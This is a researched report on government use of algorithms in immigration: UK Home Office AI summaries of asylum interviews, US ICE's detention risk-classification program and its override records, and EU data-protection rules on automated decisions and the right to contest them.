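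Open Rights Group may be right to conclude that the tool is making more errors than in the pilot, but the two figures measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Under the current rules, as Illingworth describes them, a summary fails if specialists consider it no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot make it fail. The 22 per cent may therefore include accurate summaries that were unhelpful, and miss readable, consistent ones that left out the reason the applicant fled.

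Open Rights Group also criticises how few summaries the specialists checked, which it puts at 0.3 per cent of all those produced between April and July. It assumes that the department produced about 70,000 summaries in that period, based on the department's average monthly caseload. The real total was probably lower, because the department recorded only about 160,000 asylum outcomes of every kind in all of 2025. If the total was 20,000, the specialists would have checked 1 per cent.

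A random sample of 203 summaries gives almost as good an estimate of the error rate for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the percentage checked hardly affects the estimate. It does matter to the people whose summaries no specialist checked. If 15 per cent of 20,000 summaries were faulty, 3,000 people would have had faulty summaries, and specialists would have found about 30 of them.

Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The small number of reports, like a low appeal rate, is weak evidence of accuracy, because a caseworker who relies on a summary will not notice its omissions. The department's routine checks on asylum decisions cover whether caseworkers considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was accurate.

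The policy tool has even less supervision. Norris said in April that experts were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. One mistake in the tool's output, such as wrongly describing a minority as safe in a country's capital, could lead caseworkers to refuse many applicants on the same ground.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group found that the department made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Staffing, priorities and the mix of claims may all have changed, so these figures do not prove that the tools slowed the system. But ministers cannot cite faster decisions as evidence that the pilot's time savings carried over.

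### What a refused applicant can challenge

Applicants can correct the record of their interview but not the summary, because the department does not show it to them or tell them it exists. Illingworth quotes Turley as saying in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". In an earlier answer, a minister said that the department did not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

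How much this secrecy harms an applicant depends on the mistake. Suppose a woman told her interviewer that police detained her in March and again in May, but the summary merged the two arrests. If the caseworker then refuses her claim because she "gave only one date", she can use the transcript to show that the refusal letter is wrong, even if she doesn't know that software caused the mistake.

Now suppose the summary left out the second arrest and the letter does not mention it. She may assume that the caseworker read about the arrest and thought it unimportant. Her lawyer, if she has one, might notice the omission and raise it on appeal. Without a lawyer, she may argue only against the reasons in the letter and never mention the arrest that would have won her case.

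At a full merits appeal, the judge can consider the transcript and hear from the applicant in person, so the judge may discover the arrest even if nobody knows about the summary. Judicial review is harder for an applicant who has no other option, because she has to show that the caseworker failed to consider important evidence, and the department can reply that its caseworkers are required to read everything. The summary would be useful evidence for her, especially if the refusal repeated its wording or omissions.

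Secrecy also prevents lawyers from noticing patterns. If the tool regularly mishandled accounts of sexual violence, for example, or interviews in which the applicant told events out of order, each mistake would look like one caseworker's carelessness. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in its pilot, but the pilot was too small to test for bias against other groups.

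The department could show applicants the summary when it gives them the interview record to check, since they know best what they said. This would take time, and many applicants would need someone to read the summary to them in their own language. The summary differs from a caseworker's private notes, although the department might compare the two to argue that applicants have no reason to see it. Caseworkers write notes after reading or hearing the evidence, but they may read the summary before the transcript and then look for the story it describes.

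### The legal opinion and the Home Office's answer

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that parts of the department's use of the tools were likely to be unlawful, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The opinion is not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group wants the tools suspended, but the barristers' arguments would apply to many other uses of AI by governments.

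The barristers' central argument is that fairness gives applicants a right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to see what it produces, because a mistake could send someone back to persecution. They think this argument is strongest for the interview summaries, because an applicant is well placed to correct an account of her own words.

Two other arguments concern the decision itself. Officials must take all relevant evidence into account, so a refusal could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left some of it out. A refusal could also be unlawful if it rested on an important factual mistake that came from the summary. Both arguments require the applicant to show what went wrong in her own case, which is difficult if she cannot see the summary.

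The barristers also rely on officials' duty to make reasonable enquiries before deciding, known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. In their view, the department may have to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they are biased, and whether it could save the same time without AI. This argument concerns the whole system, so it does not depend on finding a mistake in one person's summary. The opinion also raises data-protection and equality objections, including over whether applicants can correct inaccurate personal data. The Home Office had not decided by April whether to publish its data-protection assessments, and has since released them only with parts blacked out.

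The department says the tools only assist caseworkers. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. On the policy tool, he said all caseworkers had received comprehensive training. If caseworkers read all the evidence carefully, most errors in a summary should do little harm, and a good summary might help a tired official follow a long and confusing account.

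In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers have no duty to compare the tools' output with the original. A caseworker can read all the evidence, including a 50-page transcript, without checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript, particularly when the summary has no page references. They also say the training the minister cited is a general package on AI, with no details of its content or length.

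Working conditions make careful checking less likely. Tuckett found that 84 per cent of surveyed decision-makers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2 per cent thought they prioritised quality. The department raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum offices was meeting its quality targets. About 42 per cent of decision-makers left each year, typically after 11 months in the job. Under these conditions, caseworkers could easily end up checking the summaries in name only. Evidence on how people use software recommendations, such as the risk score in US immigration detention, is a further reason to measure what caseworkers do with the summaries.

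Tuckett commented only briefly on AI. He described its use as in its infancy and found that the policy tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. His inspectors gathered their evidence in 2025, before the summaries reached all caseworkers. They also found that staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with this. None of Tuckett's three recommendations was about AI. Open Rights Group wants him to inspect the tools specifically, but as of October no one independent had done so.

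His findings also show that the human system, with which the tools should be compared, does not work well. Routine checks found only 54 per cent of decisions satisfactory. The Home Office had met its own target of 75 per cent in some quarters of 2019 and 2020, long before the tools were introduced. Mistakes favoured applicants too. Reviewers checked 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 did not contain enough evidence to support the decision. A summary tool might improve such a system, but only a comparison with reliable checks could show that.

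The department may soon also use AI to draft refusal letters. In November 2025, Norris told Parliament that the department was working on a letter-writing assistant for caseworkers. If one program summarised the evidence and another drafted the reasons, an applicant could find it even harder to tell what the caseworker had considered.

### More than a year for an appeal

For now, a refused applicant normally appeals to the First-tier Tribunal, where an independent judge can reconsider the claim. This kind of appeal is the most likely to correct an omission, but it has become very slow. Appeals in the tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber that ended between October and December 2025 took an average of 58 weeks, according to EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges*. That average covers all the chamber's cases, and people still in the queue may wait longer.

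At the end of June 2026, a record 90,341 asylum appeals were waiting, more than 17 times the number at the start of the decade (Jones, 2026, *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*). The tribunal has started to catch up. In April to June 2026, its immigration and asylum chamber received 21 per cent fewer cases than a year earlier and completed 30 per cent more (Ministry of Justice, 2026, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*). But over the year as a whole, the chamber received more cases than it completed, and its open caseload rose by 48 per cent.

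A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of appealed cases and withdraws refusals it no longer wants to defend, so some never reach a judge. Tuckett found that 74 per cent of the refusals the unit withdrew in 2024 had been incorrect or partly flawed. This shows that Home Office staff can find mistakes without a hearing when they review a case. The proportion of all refusals that were flawed may be different, because the unit withdrew only the ones it doubted.

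Until recently, caseworkers could learn little from appeals because the department's new computer system couldn't send asylum offices the outcomes of appeals against their decisions. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without that data, it would also struggle to find out whether refusals based on AI summaries are overturned more often on appeal.

People without lawyers have trouble using the appeal. The Administrative Justice Council, which reviews how tribunals work, found that fewer appellants now have a representative. Many who represent themselves know little English and have only an old phone with limited data. They struggle to upload documents and to answer the Home Office's reasons for refusal, and judges often receive several disorganised bundles of evidence. One team of 20 staff had 19,000 outstanding tasks. An omission that a lawyer could find by comparing the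 transcript with the refusal may therefore go uncorrected, even though the appeal is formally a complete reconsideration.

### Who would hear appeals under the new Bill

The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would move most of these appeals from the tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The Bill is not yet law. It went from the Commons to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

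Under the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, the Home Secretary would appoint the authority's chair, its professional standards officer and its first two senior executives. The chief executive would then appoint the adjudicators who decide cases. Senior adjudicators would need to have practised law for at least two years or have equivalent experience. The Bill would also create a lower grade, executive adjudicator, and critics expect people without legal qualifications to decide appeals. In observations published by EIN, UNHCR warned that appellants would then need good legal representation even more than they do now.

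The Bill requires ministers to uphold the authority's independence and bars them from using special access to adjudicators to influence particular decisions. It also requires the authority to consider the public interest and its role as "a key part of the immigration and asylum system". Appellants who lost could appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but could challenge most other decisions only by asking the authority to review them.

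Some MPs tried to add safeguards to this system, and others tried to remove one. In UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), Siân Berry of the Greens proposed having the Judicial Appointments Commission choose the authority's members and removing the restriction on judicial review. The Conservatives Chris Philp and Matt Vickers proposed abolishing the further appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The version that went to the Lords contains none of these changes.

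The government's strongest argument is that the queue, like the American backlog, hurts refugees and helps people with weak claims stay. If the authority could hire adjudicators faster than the government can appoint judges, more people might get an answer in time. The Bill would also widen access to advice and representation, which could help wrongly refused people more than changing who decides, although UNHCR wants to know how this would work.

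In 2023, the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 asylum decision-makers without testing them for the skills the job required. Tuckett lists rushed recruitment with lower entry standards among the causes of poor decisions. If the new authority repeated that mistake, the backlog might shrink because adjudicators were missing the same errors that caseworkers missed.

Amnesty UK objects that the Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions (EIN, *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*). Some judicial scrutiny would remain through the right to go to the Upper Tribunal, but only for people able to take their case that far. The American immigration courts show how vulnerable adjudicators can be when a government department controls their jobs. The British proposal puts more distance between ministers and adjudicators,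 because ministers would not appoint them. However, the Home Secretary would choose the first person to make those appointments.

Another clause of the Bill covers speeding up cases at the request of the Home Secretary, who is also a party to the appeal. Others would allow adjudicators to treat missed deadlines or disobeyed directions as damaging an appellant's credibility. UNHCR recommends that late evidence should not automatically count against anyone. If an AI summary leaves out an applicant's second arrest, and she realises only at a late stage that the caseworker never considered it, she might have to explain the delay even though nobody had told her that a program had summarised her interview.

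## US immigration detention: a risk score that officers could overrule

The Home Office has published little about how caseworkers use AI summaries. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people the government wants to remove, kept better records of how its staff used a different kind of software. In January 2013, officers across the country began using the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that recommends whether to detain someone during their immigration case. The program stores each recommendation with the final decision, so researchers can count how often officers overrode it and in which direction.

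Detention does not settle an asylum claim, but it makes a claim much harder to win.

### How the program scored people

An officer interviews the person, searches government databases and fills in up to 178 fields. According to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, this added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. The program rates the person's danger to the public and flight risk (the risk that they will not turn up for court or removal) each as low, medium or high. It also takes into account illness, other vulnerabilities and whether the law requires detention.

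The Obama administration introduced the program to limit detention to people who posed a real risk. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe the four results it could originally give: release, detention with the option of a bond (money paid as security for turning up), detention without bond, or no recommendation, which left the choice to a supervisor. The officer had to say whether they agreed, and give reasons if they did not. A supervisor then made the final decision.

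Under the scoring rules of February 2015, some people could not get a low score. Anyone who had entered without authorisation since the start of 2014 got 14 points for flight risk. Each of five ties to the United States took off one point: living with close family, six months at the same address, military service, a citizen spouse or child, and owning property. Someone with all five still had 9 points, the lowest score in the high-risk band. The rules no longer counted several facts that bear directly on whether a person will turn up, such as whether they had a lawyer or had broken the terms of an earlier bond.

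Under these rules, an officer who typed 2014 instead of 2013 as a person's year of entry would have added 14 points to that person's score, and the person was unlikely to find out. Evans and Koulish were the first to publish the scoring method, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), more than seven years after ICE began using it.

### Which way officers departed from the advice

The inspector general published the recommendations and final decisions for 228,095 cases between July 2012 and December 2013, a period that includes a pilot:

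| Program's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, bond offered | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
| Detain, offer bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| No recommendation | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |

ICE staff overrode the program 49,861 times, or 27 per cent of the cases where it made a recommendation. In 87 per cent of those overrides, they chose something harsher than recommended. They followed 98 per cent of recommendations to detain without bond, but rejected 72 per cent of recommendations to offer bond, nearly always by denying bond.

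These officers often overrode the program's recommendations, but seldom to release anyone. Some of the harsher decisions may have been right, since an officer can learn things in an interview that the risk score leaves out. But officers would presumably also learn things in a person's favour, and they very rarely overrode a recommendation to detain.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found the same tendency in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers using the version of the program in place around the 2012 election disagreed with 33 per cent of low-danger ratings and 18 per cent of high-danger ratings. Those using the 2015 and 2016 version disagreed with 20 per cent of low-danger ratings and 2 per cent of high-danger ratings. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers fear wrongly releasing someone more than wrongly detaining someone. The public may hear about it if a released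 person commits a crime, but hardly anyone hears about a harmless person who spent months in detention.

Politics seems to have affected decisions too. Officers disagreed with low ratings more often as the 2016 election approached, although the program had not changed. On 26 September, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers disagreed with 44 per cent of low-danger ratings the next day and 53 per cent the day after, compared with 26 per cent over the surrounding six weeks. The figures for those two days could reflect an unusual batch of cases, since there were only about 115 such ratings a day. The longer rise is harder to explain this way, because Koulish and Calvo adjusted for changes in the mix of cases.

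### ICE lowered the override rate by rewriting the program

ICE changed the scoring in August 2013 and January 2014. The override rate then fell from 21.9 to 7.6 per cent of all cases, which ICE presented to the inspector general as progress. The inspector general replied that ICE was measuring whether the recommendations matched the decisions officers would have made anyway.

Suppose officers want to detain 95 of every 100 people. If the program recommends detaining 70 of them, officers will override it about 25 times. If ICE rewrites the program to recommend detaining the same 95 people as the officers, the overrides will stop, but the same people will be detained. A low override rate may therefore mean that the program is accurate, that officers defer to it, or that its designers have copied the officers' preferences. Agencies that report how rarely their staff override an automated system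 should say which of these explains the low rate.

ICE could have checked its decisions against later outcomes, but the inspector general noted that the agency did not track how often judges offered bond to people it had refused to release, or how many people absconded after the program recommended releasing them. ICE answered that it had not designed the program to predict judges' rulings, and that the program's main aims were consistency, transparency and keeping local offices in line with national priorities.

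In February 2015, ICE stopped the program from recommending bond. After that, the program recommended release only for people with low ratings on both scales, who made up 4 per cent of the roughly 160,000 later cases that Koulish and Evans examined. ICE detained 73 per cent of people without bond in the earliest period they studied and 92 per cent in the last. The new scoring contributed to the increase, but ICE was also arresting more people who had just crossed the border, many of whom the law required it to detain.

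### The end of release recommendations

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the release recommendation. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) measured the program's influence by comparing decisions made shortly before and shortly after that date. The officers and the people they arrested were much the same in both periods, so the change to the software is the likely cause of any abrupt jump in the decisions.

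The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. The program now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores that day and sent far fewer cases to supervisors without a recommendation, so Hausman could not tell how much each change contributed.

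Removing release recommendations in June 2017 made a large difference, even though officers had been overriding them well over half the time. The minority of officers who were willing to release someone may have been able to cite the recommendation if a supervisor questioned the decision. After the change, they had to argue against both the program and the supervisor.

An ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the program, according to a 2018 complaint in Justia's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. However, staff rarely used this power to release anyone. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, criminal court judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain defendants before trial, and only 12 per cent of the recommendations to release them. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may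 explain the difference, since, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

### What a detained person could see, and what a judge added

ICE put the score and recommendation in the person's file, but did not show them to the person, their lawyer or the immigration judge. A lawyer for people detained in New York told The Intercept (2020) that her clients instead received a basic form saying that ICE had decided to detain them. They had no access to a lawyer at that stage, could not submit evidence, and could not appeal within the agency, so someone whose score rested on the wrong year of entry had no chance to correct the error.

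Some people could ask an immigration judge to release them on bond. The judge made a fresh decision without seeing the program's score, so a mistaken score could not directly influence the ruling. Judges granted bond in 52 per cent of cases in fiscal 2020 and 33 per cent in fiscal 2021, according to figures Koulish and Evans cite. ICE staff had overridden only 2 per cent of recommendations to detain people without bond. The two sets of cases differ, and people with a good chance of winning were probably more likely to ask for a hearing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that judges corrected some decisions that supervisors would have left unchanged.

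Most detained people could not get such a hearing. In the data Koulish and Evans studied, almost 55 per cent were in fast removal procedures and not scheduled to see an immigration judge, and the law required ICE to detain about another 18 per cent. Just under 20 per cent were people ICE could legally have offered bond.

Detained people who did qualify for a hearing could wait weeks for it. Lawyers in a New York case alleged that people at one detention centre waited a median of 80 days to first see a judge, while American criminal courts generally hold a bail hearing within 48 hours. The detained person normally had to prove that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee, although several federal courts have since placed that burden on the government. Even people who won their release might have lost a job or a home by the time the judge ruled.

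A person who won release on bond also had to pay it. Srikantiah, in an essay on immigration bonds, notes that research from criminal courts has found no proven link between money bond and whether people flee or reoffend. Someone who cannot pay may therefore stay detained while someone who poses the same risk pays and is released.

### New York: a court order that did not last

No individual detainee could have shown that ICE was denying release to almost everyone. The New York Civil Liberties Union first had to sue ICE for the data, according to its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Hausman's analysis showed that, of the people the law allowed it to release, ICE's New York office released about 30 to 40 per cent in 2013 and 2014, but only 1 to 2 per cent in 2018 and 2019, according to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). These figures include people released on bond.

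In early 2020, the Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, brought a class action accusing the office of having an unannounced "No-Release Policy". ICE replied that its officers were deciding each case individually, and that the court could not hear the suit because the plaintiffs had not first used the procedures available to them. On 31 March, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to resume the individual assessments of flight risk and danger it had made before June 2017 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Velesaca v. Decker*).

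ICE settled the case in 2022 and agreed to give everyone covered a fair chance of release. But between January 2024 and February 2025, the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to a filing by the detainees' lawyers summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). The lawyers calculated a detention rate of 99.8 per cent, which implies the office made about 500 decisions. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice was not confined to one administration. The lawyers went back to court in March 2025, and The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the judge ordered ICE to comply with the settlement.

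The class action challenged the pattern of decisions and protected people who had no lawyer of their own, which individual bond hearings could not do. It depended on organisations with the money and expertise to obtain and analyse government data and to keep monitoring ICE after the settlement. Without that monitoring, the court might never have learned that ICE was breaking the settlement.

### Britain's enforcement tool and who must give reasons

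The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people immigration officials should act on. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials that mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay after Brexit. The group spent a year making freedom of information requests and had to complain to the regulator before the Home Office released anything useful, according to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

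Privacy International reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports the same, but it relies on the same investigation. The Home Office told the information regulator, the ICO, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO quotes this account in a decision notice. It is compatible with Privacy International's, since officials can be free to reject a recommendation and still have to do extra work to reject it.

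The extra work of explaining a rejection matters most when an official is unsure. If an explanation takes five minutes to write, an official who is certain that a recommendation is wrong will probably write it, but one who merely feels uneasy about deporting someone can avoid the work by accepting, without giving a reason. Over thousands of cases, the rule would tend to make officials accept recommendations they mildly doubt.

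There is good evidence that small amounts of paperwork change what officials do. Hausman cites Mummolo's study of a New York police requirement that officers document street stops in more detail. After it was introduced, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found something illegal. The requirement seems to have discouraged the least justified stops. But British officials, unlike the New York police, have to justify leaving someone alone rather than interfering with them.

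ICE, like the Home Office, required officers to give reasons for overriding a recommendation, yet they still overrode tens of thousands. Having to give reasons does not stop people who strongly want a different result, but it gives auditors something to check. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the program had recommended detaining, or about 3 per cent, according to HSToday's summary of a 2024 audit. The inspector general examined 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not properly justified 71 per cent of them.

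The auditors worried that ICE might be releasing dangerous people, and 328 of those released had a high danger rating. But an officer who agrees with a recommendation to detain has no override to justify, so auditors who check only releases will never find harmless people whom ICE detained needlessly. To catch both kinds of mistake, ICE would have to require reasons for every detention, whatever the program recommended.

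People affected by IPIC are unlikely to know about it. The Home Office refused to release details, saying migrants could use them to "game" the system. Lawyers at Duncan Lewis found references to IPIC only after requesting their clients' personal files. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another program in August 2025. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, Open Rights Group was still reporting in October 2026 that the Home Office often cited national security when it withheld information about its immigration software.

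### Experiments on people who receive bad advice

Governments often answer criticism of such programs by promising that a human will check the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, promising oversight that doesn't work makes things worse, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt faulty software. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the software.

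Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the draft EU AI Act and cited an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

In a much larger experiment since then by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants got advice from a system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased.

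Participants rejected the software's advice nearly half the time, but their rejections did not remove the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants tended to accept advice that agreed with their own leanings. Fair advice made the final choices less biased against one sex, though participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own account, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

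Researchers at the University of Washington found that people can follow biased advice much more closely. Participants saw five job candidates, four of them equally qualified, and chose three to interview. They chose first without AI, then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice, and they followed biased recommendations up to about 90 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The tasks or the participants may explain the difference between 55 and 90 per cent, so neither figure can be applied directly to immigration officials.

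*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on decisions in the Dutch public sector. Participants did not trust advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this tendency. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

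These later studies support Green's doubts about relying on human oversight, but they suggest a different reason why it fails. Green worried mainly that people cannot tell when software is wrong. The ICE officers and the European professionals rejected many recommendations, but based on their own preferences and their employer's. Better training in how an algorithm works would not change this. The Dutch civil servants' responses are some evidence that circumstances can change it, although one experiment after a national scandal cannot show how long the effect lasts.

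### What might help people notice errors

One option is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two alternatives, making people wait for the advice and showing it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. The task was choosing substitute ingredients for meals, so a tired official with a quota might respond differently.

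When officials record a decision before seeing a score, researchers can also measure directly how often the score changes their minds. ICE did not record officers' views this way, so Hausman had to rely on a sudden change in the software to estimate its influence.

Warnings about prejudice may help a little. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

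Requiring officials to give reasons for agreeing with a recommendation, as well as for disagreeing, would remove the shortcut that Privacy International describes. But it might not make them think harder, because they could paste in a standard phrase, as lawyers say Canadian visa officers do. If officials had to name the evidence that supports the decision, they would find it harder to comply without opening the file.

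All of these measures take time. Norris found that newer Canadian judges became less consistent as their workload rose, which suggests that extra time would help. But agencies often buy software to save time. The Home Office, for example, counted the minutes saved per case in its pilot of AI summaries. A department that does this has a reason to object to any check that uses up those minutes.

### Oversight, appeals and the appearance of fairness

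Even if human oversight misses errors, it might make people feel that a process is fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this at Delft University of Technology in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people a description of a fictional process in which an algorithm decided on loans. They varied whether the description mentioned an explanation, a human who checked for mistakes, or a right to contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

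Participants thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the decision, and they rated the information they received as fairer when they were given explanations. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating, or that it mattered whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, oversight seemed to make participants think the process was less consistent and more open to bias.

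The study does not prove that people are indifferent to human oversight. A sample of 267 can miss a small effect, and an earlier study by Nagtegaal found that public employees considered some decisions fairer when humans and algorithms made them together. A refugee whose safety depends on the result might care more about speaking to a human than someone imagining a loan application would.

Participants read about a right to contest but did not use it, so the study measured their reaction to the promise of an appeal. Even with that right, they gave low ratings to their say and their influence over the outcome. An agency might make its process look fairer by announcing an appeal that corrects few mistakes, so surveys of perceived fairness cannot replace data on how many wrong decisions are corrected.

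## European rules on human review and the right to contest

European data protection law gives people a right to human review and a right to contest, but mainly when software decides without real human involvement. An official normally signs each asylum refusal, so whether applicants have these rights depends on how much of the decision the official made, which applicants rarely know.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

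The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

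A refusal of asylum has legal effects. No contract is involved, and consent from someone who fears deportation would mean little, so an authority that wanted to automate refusals would need a law allowing it. Nearly every asylum file also contains sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Article 22 permits automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with safeguards.

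### A credit score that counted as a decision

The leading ruling on what counts as an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

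The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

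The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. It also ruled that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the result.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, so that information could hardly have described the assessment that led to the refusal.

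The judges ruled that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This right exists mainly so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one suitable approach may be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation does not prove that the decision was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed, but it can direct the person to a false date or a missing document that does. An organisation that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

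The Austrian woman had already won a final order for an explanation in October 2019. She was still trying to get it enforced more than five years later, which is longer than an asylum seeker facing removal could wait.

### An asylum refusal approved in two minutes

Suppose an asylum office in an EU country uses a program that reads interview transcripts, scores each claim from 0 to 100 and recommends a decision. It gives a woman's claim a score of 22 and recommends refusal. An official opens the file, approves the refusal two minutes later and signs the letter.

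Her lawyer could argue that the official's approval was a formality, so the refusal was solely automated. Two minutes is not enough to read a long transcript. Home Office caseworkers in the British pilot took about 49 minutes even with a summary. But the official may have interviewed the woman himself and studied the file the day before. Article 22 does not specify how much work a human must do, and SCHUFA did not settle this, because nobody disputed that the credit score was automated.

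The lawyer could also use SCHUFA to argue that the score itself was the decision. She would need to know what usually happens to claims with low scores. If officials refused 98 per cent of them, that would resemble SCHUFA, where banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The office might reply that its officials reach their own conclusions and that the program is usually right. A low override rate can have several explanations, as with the American detention records. The office could support its reply if its officials recorded their own view before seeing the score.

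The Court did not say how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score, so it is hard to predict how it would rule if officials followed 75 per cent of recommendations. SCHUFA also involved two separate companies, while the asylum office both runs the program and issues the refusal. The gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller here, since the office can obtain the information itself, but the office could still avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the refusal. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023), Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied the ruling more widely on the day it came out, comparing credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

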